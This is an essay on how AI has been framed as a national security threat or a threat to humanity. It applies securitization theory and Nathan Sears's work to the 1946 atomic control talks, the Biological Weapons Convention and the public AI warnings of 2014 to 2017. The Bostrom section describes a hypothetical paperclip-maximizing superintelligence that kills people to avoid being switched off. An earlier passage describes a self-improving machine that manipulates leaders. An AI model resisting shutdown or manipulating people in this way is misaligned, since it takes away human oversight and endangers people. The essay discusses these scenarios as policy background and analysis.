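# Artificial intelligence as a national security issue and as a threat to humanity: the competing framings since 2014

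## What it means to treat AI as a security issue

Securitization is the process by which people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival that justifies measures outside normal politics. Scholars of international relations developed the idea in the 1990s. Since 2014, people have tried to securitize artificial intelligence (AI) in two ways. One is national securitization, in which the nation is in danger, usually from a rival state, and the remedy is strength or a lead over that rival. The other is humanity securitization, in which AI itself endangers the human species and the remedy is shared restraint among states.

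The case for a humanity securitization rests on catastrophic AI risk, the possibility that AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. This is somewhat wider than "existential risk", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for the risk of the early extinction of intelligent life from Earth or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential (quoted in Hobson and Corry 2023, *Existential security*). If terrorists used AI to design a pandemic that killed a hundred million people, it would be a catastrophe even if humanity recovered. Many of the warnings concern superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. Catastrophic risk and superintelligence are separate ideas, though. Terrorists might not need a superintelligence to design their pandemic, and a government may want superintelligence for national advantage without believing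 that it would ever escape human control.

### How an issue becomes a security matter

The theory comes from the Copenhagen School, a group of researchers at the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute whose best-known members are Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) traces it to a dispute over the meaning of "security". The word had traditionally meant a state's ability to defend itself by military means, and a new generation of scholars wanted it to cover poverty, human rights and the environment as well. The Copenhagen researchers worried that calling poverty a security problem would invite the state to respond as it does to enemies, outside the usual legal and political limits. *Security* (1998), which Buzan and Wæver wrote with Jaap de Wilde, takes a middle course. It argues that any kind of issue, whether military, economic or environmental, can become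 a security issue, but only when someone presents it as a matter of survival.

In their account, a speaker with some authority declares that a particular thing, the *referent object*, is in mortal danger. This is most often the state, but it can be an industry, a religious community or an animal species. The speaker adds that the danger is urgent and claims the right to take *extraordinary measures*, steps that normal politics would not allow, such as secrecy, bans, emergency powers or limits on sovereignty. This is a *securitizing move*, and it succeeds only if the relevant audience accepts it. Without that acceptance, the speaker has no mandate for such measures.

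E-IR's *Securitisation Theory*, a textbook chapter, uses France's response to the November 2015 Paris attacks as an example. President François Hollande declared that France was at war with an army of jihadists. The referent object was France, which he said was under attack because it was a country of liberty. He called destroying the Islamic State group a necessity and announced border controls and a state of emergency. The chapter counts this as a successful securitization because the emergency gave the security forces controversial powers at home and French strikes in Syria increased. Copenhagen scholars call such a declaration a speech act, the philosopher J. L. Austin's term for words that do something as well as describe something, like "I do" at a wedding. In their view, Hollande's words helped turn the attacks into a war.

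The audience is the least developed part of the theory, as Wæver has more or less conceded. The survey article *'Securitization' revisited* points out that the 1998 book requires only that an argument gain enough "resonance" to make emergency measures possible, and gives no test of how much is enough. There may also be several audiences. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the British prime minister, Tony Blair, failed to win over public opinion but won the agreement of Parliament, which let him act. The article calls the people who can empower the speaker the "enabling audience". One scholar has proposed treating a change of policy as the sign of acceptance, which helps, although policies change by degrees.

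Many of the people who have warned about AI are scientists and company leaders, who cannot declare an emergency. E-IR classes academics, journalists and think tanks as "functional actors", who influence how an issue is presented but lack the power to move it beyond normal politics. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) treats scientists as securitizing actors in their own right because of their expertise. Under either classification, the enabling audience for a warning about AI is a government. Signatures and headlines are weak evidence that a government has accepted the warning, so it is better to look at what the government did afterwards.

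An issue is "securitized" when people come to accept it as a threat, whether or not the danger is real. Far more people die in traffic each year than in terrorist attacks, as Critical Legal Thinking observes, yet since September 2001 states have securitized terrorism and taken road deaths as a given. The theorists study how the Islamic State group came to count as a certain kind of threat, without denying that it existed or organized attacks in Europe. Another scholar, Rita Floyd, does want to speak of objective threats. By her definition, quoted in an essay on E-IR, such a threat endangers the survival of a person, a group or a political order even if nobody has noticed it. Governments may therefore ignore a correct warning about AI, or mobilize against a rival whose AI programme poses little danger to them.

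Scholars disagree about whether securitization is desirable. Wæver prefers to see issues return to normal politics. Some critics reply that climate change is so dire that governments should securitize it, because nothing less would mobilize the necessary resources. People who fear extinction from AI can make the same argument.

### Why nations hold loyalty better than humanity does

Speakers make most securitizing moves on behalf of states or groups of roughly that size. *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (Buzan and Wæver, 2009) examines securitization above that level. The Copenhagen School had argued that the middle level of world politics, where states and similar groups face one another, would be the most active, because such groups easily cast each other as threats and because speakers who appeal on behalf of individuals or the whole international system struggle to find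 an audience.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suggest that identity explains this. A nation or a civilization has a clear "other", and facing it strengthens its members' sense of belonging. Humanity has no such rival. A French citizen in 2015 could easily tell who "we" and "they" were, whereas someone who wants to defend humanity against AI has to imagine a "we" that includes rival nations.

Buzan and Wæver thought that security claims on a scale above the state sometimes take hold. They called this *macrosecuritization*, which groups many national security concerns under one larger threat. Suppose Washington worries most about terrorists using AI to design a pathogen, and Beijing about AI systems slipping out of official control. A macrosecuritization of AI would tie both worries to a single danger, and each government could then see its own precautions as part of a common effort. A humanity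 securitization is a macrosecuritization in which the referent object is the whole human species.

No world government exists to act on a claim that AI threatens humanity, so the great powers have to accept it. These are the few states whose agreement decides whether a global measure works, and for AI they are chiefly the United States and China. The political scientist Nathan Sears gave rivalry among great powers as the main cause of "macrosecuritization failure", his term for cases where states do not respond sufficiently to a credible warning of a threat to humanity.

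Hobson and Corry have a different worry, that a successful warning on behalf of humanity could still lead to harsh measures against many people. Somebody has to decide what humanity is and what protecting it requires, and a powerful state or a small elite could pass off its own interests as those of the species. People have committed plenty of violence in the name of humanity and civilization. The language of security also developed around sovereign states and their enemies, and Hobson and Corry doubt that anyone can apply it to the whole planet without bringing along the habits of national security. Their example is Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", in which concern about dangerous inventions leads to global surveillance.

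### Threats, risks and normal politics

Governments handle most dangers without declaring an emergency. Corry (2012), in *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, separates threats from risks by how they cause harm. A threat is a direct cause, such as an army on the border. A risk is a condition that makes harm possible, such as a town's location on a flood plain. A government can try to defeat an army, but the sensible response to a flood plain is long-term precaution.

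Policy documents that treat a problem as a threat differ from those that treat it as a risk in their vocabulary and in whom they put in charge. *Dutch national climate change adaptation policy through a securitization lens* (2023) includes a checklist for telling the two approaches apart. Threat-based texts use words like "urgent", "survival" and "emergency", and assign the work to soldiers and police. Risk-based texts use words like "probability", "resilience" and "uncertainty", and rely on risk scientists, insurers and computer models. Dutch flood defence shows that a government can take extensive measures against a danger that involves no enemy. It has its own law, a commissioner and a fund of about €1.25 billion a year until 2032.

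*Variations of riskification* (Barquet, Morsut and colleagues, 2024) illustrates normal politics with the familiar case of education policy, where officials and interest groups use the usual legislative procedures to pursue goals that have little to do with the security of the state.

Threat-based security permits secrecy and largely unconstrained action in the name of survival, while risk-based security permits precautions and safety margins before anyone can show that harm is coming. In normal politics, a safety measure has to compete with other priorities, and its supporters may have to accept a weaker version.

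Scholars disagree about how the risk approach relates to securitization. Corry regards the two as distinct, while Barquet and colleagues place the risk approach on a scale between full securitization and normal policymaking. They also warn that it can do harm. Threat-based security shifts power towards political executives and security agencies, but risk management is often done by experts out of public view, and presenting danger as present everywhere can justify controls on a whole population. In the four European cities they studied, the risk approach depoliticized climate adaptation, and they suggest that its lack of urgency may hold back bolder measures.

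Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, who coded twenty-five American texts on AI, favour the risk approach because it lets states take a danger seriously without a permanent emergency, which helps them agree. But someone who expects an AI catastrophe within a few years will wonder whether the risk approach is fast enough.

### One AI model under four descriptions

Suppose an American company trains a model that can break into well-defended computer networks and give expert help with biology. How the government responds to those abilities depends a good deal on how it describes the model.

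An American defence official might call AI a weapon that China could steal. The nation is then the referent object, and China is the enemy. The government would want to protect the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because a thief with a copy of them and enough computers can run the model. It might order the company to harden its networks, vet its staff and keep its methods secret, and it might also hurry to build a stronger model. Officials in Beijing could not be sure that the American programme was defensive, so they would have reason to speed up their own. Both countries would end up less safe, which scholars call the security dilemma. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells consider an extreme case in which a state that fears falling behind for good attacks its rival's data centres first.

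A scientist might conclude that the same model endangers everyone, because terrorists could use it or because nobody can be sure of controlling its successors. If so, a lead over China is no protection. The response would be to limit all states, for example by halting training beyond some level of ability, or by creating an international agency to register and control every powerful system, with foreign inspectors in American data centres. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think governments would probably have to securitize AI before they could set up such a compulsory scheme. The audience to be persuaded would have to include the Chinese government as well as the American one.

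A regulator sees an AI model as a source of possible harm that needs monitoring. She would want test results, accident reports and safeguards on the model's answers about biology for as long as companies sold such models. President Biden's 2023 executive order partly took this approach by requiring developers of models above a certain threshold to report on their training and test results. The order also shows how blurred the boundary is between risk-based and normal politics. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify its language as mostly risk-based, but they point out that such reporting rules are standard in the drug and aviation industries and fit easily within normal politics.

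A trade minister may see AI only as a product, in which case the argument is about prices, copyright, jobs and who is liable when the model makes a mistake. The minister can trade some safety for growth, which is very hard to defend once people believe survival is at stake.

A single measure can fit several of these descriptions. Guarding a model's weights against Chinese spies also keeps them from terrorists, so a national securitization can make people in other countries safer without anyone intending it. Limits on what a model will explain about pathogens have the same double effect. But a national securitization can also lead states to arm themselves with AI and to take less care in a race, which works directly against shared restraint. If a government tightens security at an AI company, that alone does not show which danger it had in mind, so one also has to look at its stated reasons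 and its other actions.

### Security as routine

Some security measures begin without a speech. Later scholars, many of them drawing on the French thinkers Michel Foucault and Pierre Bourdieu, shifted attention from declarations to everyday practice. Police, intelligence officers, customs staff and border guards help define what counts as dangerous, often through their routine work. *'Securitization' revisited* treats the study of such practices as adding to the study of speech, not replacing it. Some approaches, including that of the political scientist Thierry Balzacq, also drop the sharp division between normal and exceptional politics.

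AI policy includes much of this routine work. Officials who decide which computer chips need an export licence treat AI as a security matter, as do staff at a government institute who test whether a new model could help with cyberattacks. Neither group has to persuade the public that the nation's survival is at stake. Their work is also hard to place among the three approaches, since an export licence is ordinary paperwork but can rest on a judgement that the buyer's country is a threat.

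## Why states have acted together against some threats to humanity and not others

In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union tried to agree on the control of atomic weapons and failed, although leading scientists and many politicians wanted an agreement. In 1972 they signed a treaty giving up biological weapons. Nathan Sears built a theory to explain why states act together against some threats to humanity and do little about others. He defended it as a doctoral dissertation at the University of Toronto in October 2022 (Lecavalier and Stiles, 2023, *Remembering the scholarship of Nathan Sears*) and died the following March.

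### Sears's theory

Governments and scholars already spoke of national security, which protects the state, and human security, which protects individual people. In *Existential Security*, Sears (2020) argued that neither idea fits dangers of human origin that could bring down civilization or end the species, and he thought national security could even make such dangers worse. He proposed "existential security", which protects humankind.

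Sears then judged that the United States, Russia and China were the states with the material capacity to destroy humanity, and he counted them as the great powers for that reason (Haydn Belfield, *Nathan Sears*, 2023).

Sears's dissertation is about macrosecuritization failure. He defines this as a case in which someone with a reasonable claim to speak on an issue calls it an existential threat to humanity and proposes extraordinary action to survive it, but states do not respond in a way "sufficient to reduce or neutralize the danger". The definition excludes cases where states ignore someone without such a claim, or a warning that comes without a remedy.

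Macrosecuritization can succeed if the great powers agree that the threat is real and comes before their other concerns, but it fails if rivalry between them prevails. Sears thought that each government hears two competing stories. A physicist may tell the president that a new weapon endangers everyone and that all states should give it up, while a general may tell him that the enemy is building the weapon and that the country must have it first. Macrosecuritization fails if leaders are more afraid of the enemy than of the weapon.

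Sears named three conditions that influence which story prevails. The first is how stable the distribution of power is. A government that sees a rival catching up has more to lose if the rival cheats, so it is less able to promise restraint than one that expects the balance to last. The second is the power and interests of the people at home who speak for security, such as military chiefs, scientists and officials, who differ in how easily they can reach the leader and in what they would gain from an arms programme. The third is what leaders themselves believe about the threat.

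Sears surveyed ten issues and counted four as at least partial successes: nuclear proliferation, biological weapons, the hole in the ozone layer, and nuclear winter, the prospect that smoke from burning cities would block the sun and ruin harvests. The other six were the international control of atomic energy, the prohibition of nuclear weapons, global warming, the more recent campaign over a climate emergency, the loss of biodiversity, and AI. He studied three of the ten in detail: atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI from 2014.

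### Atomic energy, 1942 to 1946

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr began to lobby for international control of the atomic bomb more than a year before the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme to build it, carried out its first test. He met the British prime minister, Winston Churchill, in May 1944 and President Franklin Roosevelt in August. He urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and to open negotiations before an arms race began. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) points out that Bohr did not say how control would work.

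Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed much of American wartime science, reached a similar conclusion that September by thinking about American security. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, they expected the American and British lead to last three or four years at most, and believed that after that only international agreements against secret research and surprise attack could keep the two countries safe.

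After the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, international control of atomic energy went from an idea in private memoranda to official policy within months. Zaidi and Dafoe give several reasons. People expected the next great war to wipe out cities, and the last one had left them open to radical ideas. The United Nations was new. The scientists who had built the bomb were famous, and they organized a campaign for its control. The secretary of state, James Byrnes, had taken a hard line with the Soviets but changed course when he found that the bomb was not helping him in negotiations. In Moscow that December, the Soviets agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy, but insisted that it answer on security matters to the Security Council, where they had a veto.

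Byrnes asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to work out a policy. Its consultants, who included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and were led by David Lilienthal, the head of a federal power agency, finished their report on 16 March 1946. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would own the world's supply of uranium and other bomb material and run every plant that could contribute to a weapon. States could keep power stations that used fuel treated so that nobody could make a bomb from it. Experts at the time wrongly believed that this was possible. The authority would spread its plants across many countries, so that no state would end up with all of them if the scheme collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs in stages.

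The consultants did not think that inspectors alone could stop states from cheating. According to a history by Los Alamos National Laboratory, they wanted the international agency to do its own research because an agency that only enforced rules would fall behind the science and fail to recognize new dangers. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* explains that they left out penalties to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union.

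President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to negotiate. Baruch kept most of the plan but made it harsher. On 14 June 1946 he presented it to the new commission as "the last, best hope of earth". Violators would face certain punishment that no member of the Security Council could veto. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the plan also began with a survey of Soviet resources. Moscow would have had to reveal its secrets at the start, while Washington could have pulled out halfway having given up very little.

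Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, and each country would punish violators under its own laws. Measures to ensure compliance would come afterwards. Only the United States had any bombs to destroy. Each government had therefore proposed that the other take the first large risk.

Neither side changed its position over the next six months. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that by the middle of 1946 both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda. That October, the Soviet diplomat A. A. Sobolev privately told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its own policies "without any interference or control from the outside". American officials would not give up the bomb without firm controls while Soviet troops remained in Europe and American troops were going home. At the end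 of December, ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, and by 1959 it and the United States together had more than 10,000 nuclear weapons.

Sears's three conditions all favoured rivalry. The balance of power was very unstable, since the United States had a nuclear monopoly that its own advisers expected to lose within a few years. The scientists had prestige, but a financier who wanted punishments ran the negotiations. As for the leaders' beliefs, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in* reports that Truman was only half persuaded of the need for international control and that Stalin seems never to have considered it. It summarises *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article that builds on Sears's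 work and addresses how states came to adopt the bomb and then could not get rid of it.

The case fits the theory, but it is hard to tell how much the framing mattered, because there were many causes that could each have produced the same result. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", since the two governments also had conflicting interests around the world and had increasingly distrusted each other since early 1945.

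### Biological weapons, 1968 to 1972

By the middle of 1969 the American chemical and biological weapons programmes were under attack at home and abroad, and Britain was proposing a treaty on biological weapons alone. The State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention* shows that Melvin Laird, the secretary of defense, requested a review. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, recommended it to President Richard Nixon. The review was ordered on 28 May, the date given in the Meselson Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969*, and was the first comprehensive one in more than fifteen years. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the president's science advisers and the State Department contributed, and the Pentagon was divided.

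On 25 November Nixon announced that the United States would destroy its entire stock of biological agents and limit its research to defences such as vaccines. He said these weapons had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics and harm future generations. He did not wait for a Soviet promise. State Department historians say the unilateral decision was meant to clear the way for the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, and for a new convention against biological weapons.

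The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took full effect in 1975. It bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, but it created no inspectorate. A government that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the accused may hold a veto. Baruch had refused to accept that arrangement for atomic weapons. When Nixon sent the treaty to the Senate on 10 August 1972, he said it would improve the security of "the United States and the world community" (Byron, *The Biological Weapons Convention*, 2012).

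The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention but secretly built what Belfield calls the largest biological weapons programme ever, and the only one with a capacity close to that of nuclear weapons. He would have liked to ask Sears whether the convention should count as a success. It is a doubtful one by Sears's own definition. The great powers agreed on a text, but the danger was hardly neutralized when one of them went on making biological weapons on an unprecedented scale.

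It is also unclear whether the humanity framing prevailed, even in Washington. Nixon's warnings about epidemics and future generations suggest that it did, as does his decision to give up biological weapons while the Soviet Union kept its own. A government that thought only about the military balance would normally have asked for something in return.

But a strategist who cared only about American power could have given the same advice. The United States already had a huge nuclear arsenal, and weapons with unpredictable effects are of little use to a general. Cheap weapons of mass killing would mostly have helped countries too poor to build nuclear ones, so a worldwide ban suited Washington. The Virtual Biosecurity Center's *President Nixon’s Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (2013), which summarizes a case study, attributes the decision to international,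 domestic, bureaucratic and personal factors. The National Security Archive notes that neither Nixon nor Kissinger mentioned the decision in his memoirs. This omission proves little, but it would be odd if they believed they had helped to save humanity.

Most plausibly, the United States found the humanity argument easy to accept because its national interest already favored the same course. Lewis-Jones (2025) observes in *Addressing humanity’s failure to establish existential security* that national security and the survival of humanity are often intertwined. Soviet leaders evidently calculated differently. They signed the treaty, but they would hardly have gone on to make so many germ weapons if they had believed that these endangered everyone, themselves included.

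### Is the explanation circular?

In 2024, a writer used Sears's theory to argue against former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's case for an American race to superintelligence, and readers objected that the theory's explanation was circular. Macrosecuritization failure is defined as states not doing enough to protect humanity. If a historian's only evidence that national securitization prevailed is that states put their own security first, she has described the failure again without finding its cause.

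She can avoid this by using evidence other than the outcome to establish how leaders framed the issue. For 1946, she has Sobolev's blunt account of Soviet aims, given two months before the vote, and American officials' explanations at the time of why they would not give up the bomb. For 1969, she can read what each agency told the National Security Council before Nixon decided. Sears's three conditions also help, since a historian can judge whether the balance of power was stable, or who had influence with the president, without knowing the outcome.

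This makes the theory testable, but the framing might still not be a cause of what states do. Leaders who distrust a rival will speak of national danger and will also refuse to disarm, and the distrust may explain both. In Sears's theory, the balance of power, the strength of the lobbies and the leader's beliefs shape the framing. If those three conditions are enough to determine whether states act together, "national securitization" may be little more than a name for the result.

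Rivalry alone cannot explain why the two states signed one treaty and not the other, because they were rivals in both 1946 and 1972. The framing may explain it, but the weapons also differed, and so did what each state would lose by giving them up.

How much states had to give up explains a good deal of Sears's list. The treaty against nuclear proliferation let five states keep their nuclear weapons, and saving the ozone layer meant replacing one family of industrial chemicals. The failed efforts would have required the great powers to give up nuclear weapons or the fossil fuels that ran their economies. Sears could answer that the size of a sacrifice depends partly on framing, because giving up an arsenal looks like a small sacrifice to a government that expects it to kill its own citizens. That is a fair point, but it does not show that a different framing would have been enough to make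 the great powers act together.

Other scholars explain weak cooperation mainly by factors other than framing. The political scientist Florian Rabitz argues that when a technology is new, uncertainty about it and states' unequal material capacities create a collective action problem too severe for strong agreements. The problem eases with time, but by then societies have organized themselves around the technology. In *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024) find that officials dealing with nuclear weapons and climate change tended to "eternalize" the threat, treating it as a lasting condition of politics.

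*My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in* combines both ideas with Sears's. People did not agree that the bomb threatened humanity when scientists invented it, and by the time most did, governments had built their defences on it. According to the article, people widely believe that nuclear weapons make major wars rarer but far more destructive when they happen. The risk looks acceptable to each leader, who holds office for only a few years, but it adds up over generations. Surveys suggest that many Americans and Russians see a sizable chance that nuclear war will kill them, yet most do not name it among their country's biggest problems. On this account, a danger can persist for decades even when nobody is stirring up fear of an enemy.

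Ten issues are too few to decide between these explanations, and they are not independent, since four concern nuclear weapons and two concern the climate. Zaidi and Dafoe treat the early atomic negotiations as a single observation, in which one large shock could have changed the result, and they recommend studying how people reasoned at each step instead of drawing lessons from the outcome. Sears's theory is more useful for that kind of work than for prediction. A historian using it would ask whom the leader listened to, what that person stood to gain and whom the leader feared.

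### Who speaks for humanity

Sears wanted humanity securitization to succeed more often, which worries Hobson and Corry. He had assumed that the logic of security stays the same whatever one protects, so humankind can take the place of the state. But in the tradition he borrowed from, a sovereign decides what is in danger and what must be done about it. Hobson and Corry fear that on a planetary scale this role would fall to a "global security elite" working through the existing international hierarchy. They add that people have often defined humanity to exclude others, for instance by classing them as savages who belonged to nature. Talk of a single vulnerable species also hides how unequally people cause extreme dangers and suffer from them.

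The events of 1946 partly support them. Baruch claimed to speak for the whole world when he presented the American plan, which let the United States keep its bombs until the last stage. Gromyko's Soviet draft called violations a "crime against humanity," but it would have disarmed only the United States, since no other country had atomic bombs.

Sears acknowledged the difficulty himself in a 2020 conversation that Belfield quotes. He asked "who defines 'humanity' and for what ends?" and admitted that his work had obscured differences between people.

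Lewis-Jones's *The Competing Securitisation Moves of Nuclear Deterrence and Humanity's Survival* can be used to answer critics who refuse to speak for humanity. He adopts Rita Floyd's principle that securitization can be right only against a real threat, and he wants to weigh the risks of securitization on humanity's behalf against those of the national securitization that already exists. Nuclear deterrence lets a handful of governments stake everyone's survival on its never failing, and a critic who refuses to speak for humanity leaves that arrangement in place. Lewis-Jones concedes that mistakes made at the global level would do global harm. He is also willing to consider a world government with a monopoly of nuclear force, which is close to what Hobson and Corry fear.

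An appeal to humanity is a poor cover for ambition when the measure it supports first restrains the strongest state. When Nixon warned that biological weapons could cause epidemics and harm future generations, the immediate result was that the United States destroyed its own stockpile. This created no global police force and gave no elite authority over anyone. But the Biological Weapons Convention, which gave nobody new powers, also had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union could violate it for years. The proposed Atomic Development Authority might have caught violations, but to do so it would have held a worldwide monopoly over the most dangerous technology of its day.

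## The first public warnings that AI threatens humanity, 2014 to 2017

Sears's third case, artificial intelligence, begins in 2014. Over the next three years, a philosopher, several scientists and the head of a car company warned the public that machines more intelligent than people could wipe out humanity. Unlike Niels Bohr, who took his warning about the atomic bomb privately to Churchill and Roosevelt, they addressed newspaper readers, students, other researchers and, in 2017, a meeting of American state governors.

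### Bostrom, Hawking and Musk in 2014

In May 2014 the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell responded in The Independent to *Transcendence*, a Hollywood film about a superhuman machine. They wrote that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last, "unless we learn how to avoid the risks". They argued that no law of physics prevents matter from being arranged to compute better than a human brain, and that a machine with this ability could repeatedly improve its own design until it could manipulate leaders and develop weapons that people could not understand.

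The four scientists added that the effect of AI depends in the short term on who controls it, and in the long term on whether anyone can. A government that thinks mainly about the short term will want to control AI before its rivals do. Only the long-term worry gives rivals a reason to hold back together. The scientists complained that hardly anyone outside a few small non-profit institutes was studying the problem, and urged readers to ask what they could do about it, but they did not ask governments to hold back.

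In *Superintelligence*, published in the summer of 2014, Nick Bostrom argued that humanity's fate would come to depend on a superintelligent machine, just as the fate of many animals now depends more on humans than on the animals themselves. People have one advantage because they "get to make the first move", as the Oxford Martin School (2014) put it in its launch notice for the book.

In Oxford Martin School's *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, Bostrom described how a machine could endanger people without hating them. He imagined a superintelligence whose only goal was to make as many paperclips as possible. It might kill people to stop them from switching it off, since being switched off would mean fewer paperclips, and it might use the atoms in their bodies to make more. He thought most possible goals would have similar results. The task was therefore to find a goal that would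 truly benefit humanity and then to work out how to build the first superintelligence with that goal, which nobody yet knew how to do.

The book became a bestseller. Admirers compared it to *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's 1962 book about pesticides, and Bill Gates recommended it (Khatchadourian, 2015, *The Doomsday Invention*). Near the end, in a passage quoted in Chace's review, Bostrom likens humanity to small children playing with a bomb. He thinks the sensible thing would be to put it down and fetch an adult, but he sees no "grown-up in sight". In the terms of securitization theory, he doubted that his warning had an enabling audience.

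Elon Musk, who ran the electric car company Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, recommended the book on Twitter on 3 August. His message, reproduced in *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (Pasick, 2014), called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". That October he told students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat", in remarks published by CSER, a Cambridge research centre that studies existential risk. He also tentatively asked for state action, saying he was coming round to the idea of "some regulatory oversight", perhaps by international bodies as well as national ones.

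In December, Hawking went further, telling the BBC that "the development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race" (*Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*). He argued that such a machine would redesign itself ever faster, and that humans, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete. He was answering a question about the software that helped him speak, and the BBC's report mentions no action that he recommended.

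### Two open letters in 2015

The Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run charity that Tegmark helped to found, held a conference on AI in Puerto Rico at the start of January 2015. The institute then published an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), which CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) dates to 11 January. The letter's signatories came to include Hawking, Musk, Bostrom, the founders of the AI company DeepMind, the heads of several academic departments, and Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, three pioneers of the neural networks behind modern AI.

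The letter is much milder than the statements of 2014. It mentions "potential pitfalls" but not extinction or superintelligence, so it does not present humanity or anything else as facing a threat to its survival. Its central demand is that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do", and the remedy it proposes is more research. The signatories were mainly addressing their own profession, whose magazine later printed the text as a letter to the editor, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dietterich and colleagues, 2015). Stop Killer Robots (2015), a coalition that campaigns against autonomous weapons, reported that Musk gave $10 million for research grants four days after the letter appeared. His donation began to meet the request for research without any government action.

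The Future of Life Institute's second letter, *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), was far more specific. Researchers presented it on 28 July at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. The signatories warned that weapons able to select and attack targets without human intervention would be feasible "within years, not decades", and that if one major military power pushed ahead, a global arms race was "virtually inevitable". Because such weapons need no rare materials, they expected armies to mass-produce them and terrorists, dictators and warlords to eventually buy them on the black market. The signatories called this a question for humanity, but they warned of assassinated politicians, subdued populations and persecuted ethnic groups, and did not claim that humanity would die out.

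The letter's signatories asked for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". Their definition excluded cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones for which humans choose the targets. They cited precedents including the treaties against chemical weapons, biological weapons and blinding lasers. Toby Walsh, one of the organizers, told Communications of the ACM (2015) that the letter was meant to "help move the UN talks along". It was the only warning in these years that called on states to prohibit something and went to a body that could do so.

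### Musk's appeal to the governors

On 15 July 2017 Musk told the National Governors Association in Rhode Island that AI was "the greatest risk we face as a civilization" (Morris, *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the 'Greatest Risk We Face'*, 2017). He cited his access to the most advanced systems as the basis for his authority. He wanted governments to oversee the technology before anything went wrong, saying, "By the time we are reactive in AI regulation, it's too late" (Futurism, *Elon Musk*, 2017).

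To explain why people were not more worried, he said the danger seemed so ethereal that they would not know how to react until they saw robots "going down the street killing people". The Sociable's *AI is so ethereal that people don’t understand its ‘existential risk’* (2017) reported the remark.

AppleMagazine's *Elon Musk Talks Cars And Humanity's Fate With Governors* (2017) reports that Musk began that day by asking some of the governors to lift state laws that stopped Tesla from selling cars directly to customers. Governors could act on that request, but the most they could have done about superintelligence was to regulate companies within their own states, because they cannot negotiate treaties or direct national defence research. Musk addressed rivalry between countries that September, when he warned of a third world war in response to Vladimir Putin's remark that the leader in AI would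 rule the world.

### The sceptics and the replies to them

Many AI researchers thought the danger was far too speculative to worry about. Khatchadourian points out that the systems of the time could barely guide a robot to open a door. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, called the fear a "Frankenstein complex". Another leading researcher said he did not worry about the danger for the same reason he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. Jaron Lanier, a researcher at Microsoft, saw the debate as religious rather than technological, with people turning to metaphysics to cope with being human.

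Hawking and his co-authors had already answered the objection that the danger was far off. They argued that if an advanced alien civilization sent a message saying it would arrive in a few decades, people would not wait until it arrived to prepare. On this view, a danger that is decades away can call for preparation now if the preparation takes a long time.

The comparison with Mars also assumes that the danger would grow slowly. Settlers on Mars would see their towns filling up and have time to act. Bostrom feared an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine improves itself too quickly for anyone to respond. The sceptics could fairly say that no one had seen such an event or knew that it was possible, but they had no proof that it was impossible. Rollo Carpenter, who created the chatbot Cleverbot, accepted much the same facts as Hawking but was more optimistic about the outcome. He told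 the BBC that people would stay in charge of the technology "for a decently long time". Yet he expected full AI within the next few decades, and he said that nobody could know whether it would help people, sideline them or destroy them.

Other critics thought the warnings themselves would do harm. Some researchers told Khatchadourian that Bostrom's ideas distracted people from AI's existing benefits and moral problems. Mark Zuckerberg, the founder of Facebook, responded to Musk's speech to the governors by publicly calling talk of doomsday irresponsible (Fortune, 2017). Musk retorted that Zuckerberg had a limited understanding of the subject.

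The signatories of the two letters took the worry about a backlash seriously. In January they presented safety as part of making AI useful and opened with the hope of ending disease and poverty, which is presumably why Etzioni and LeCun could sign. In July they used the same worry to argue against killer robots, which they said would turn the public against AI and deprive society of its benefits. The clearest early effect of the warnings on research was an increase in funding, through $10 million from Musk.

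### The Obama administration's response

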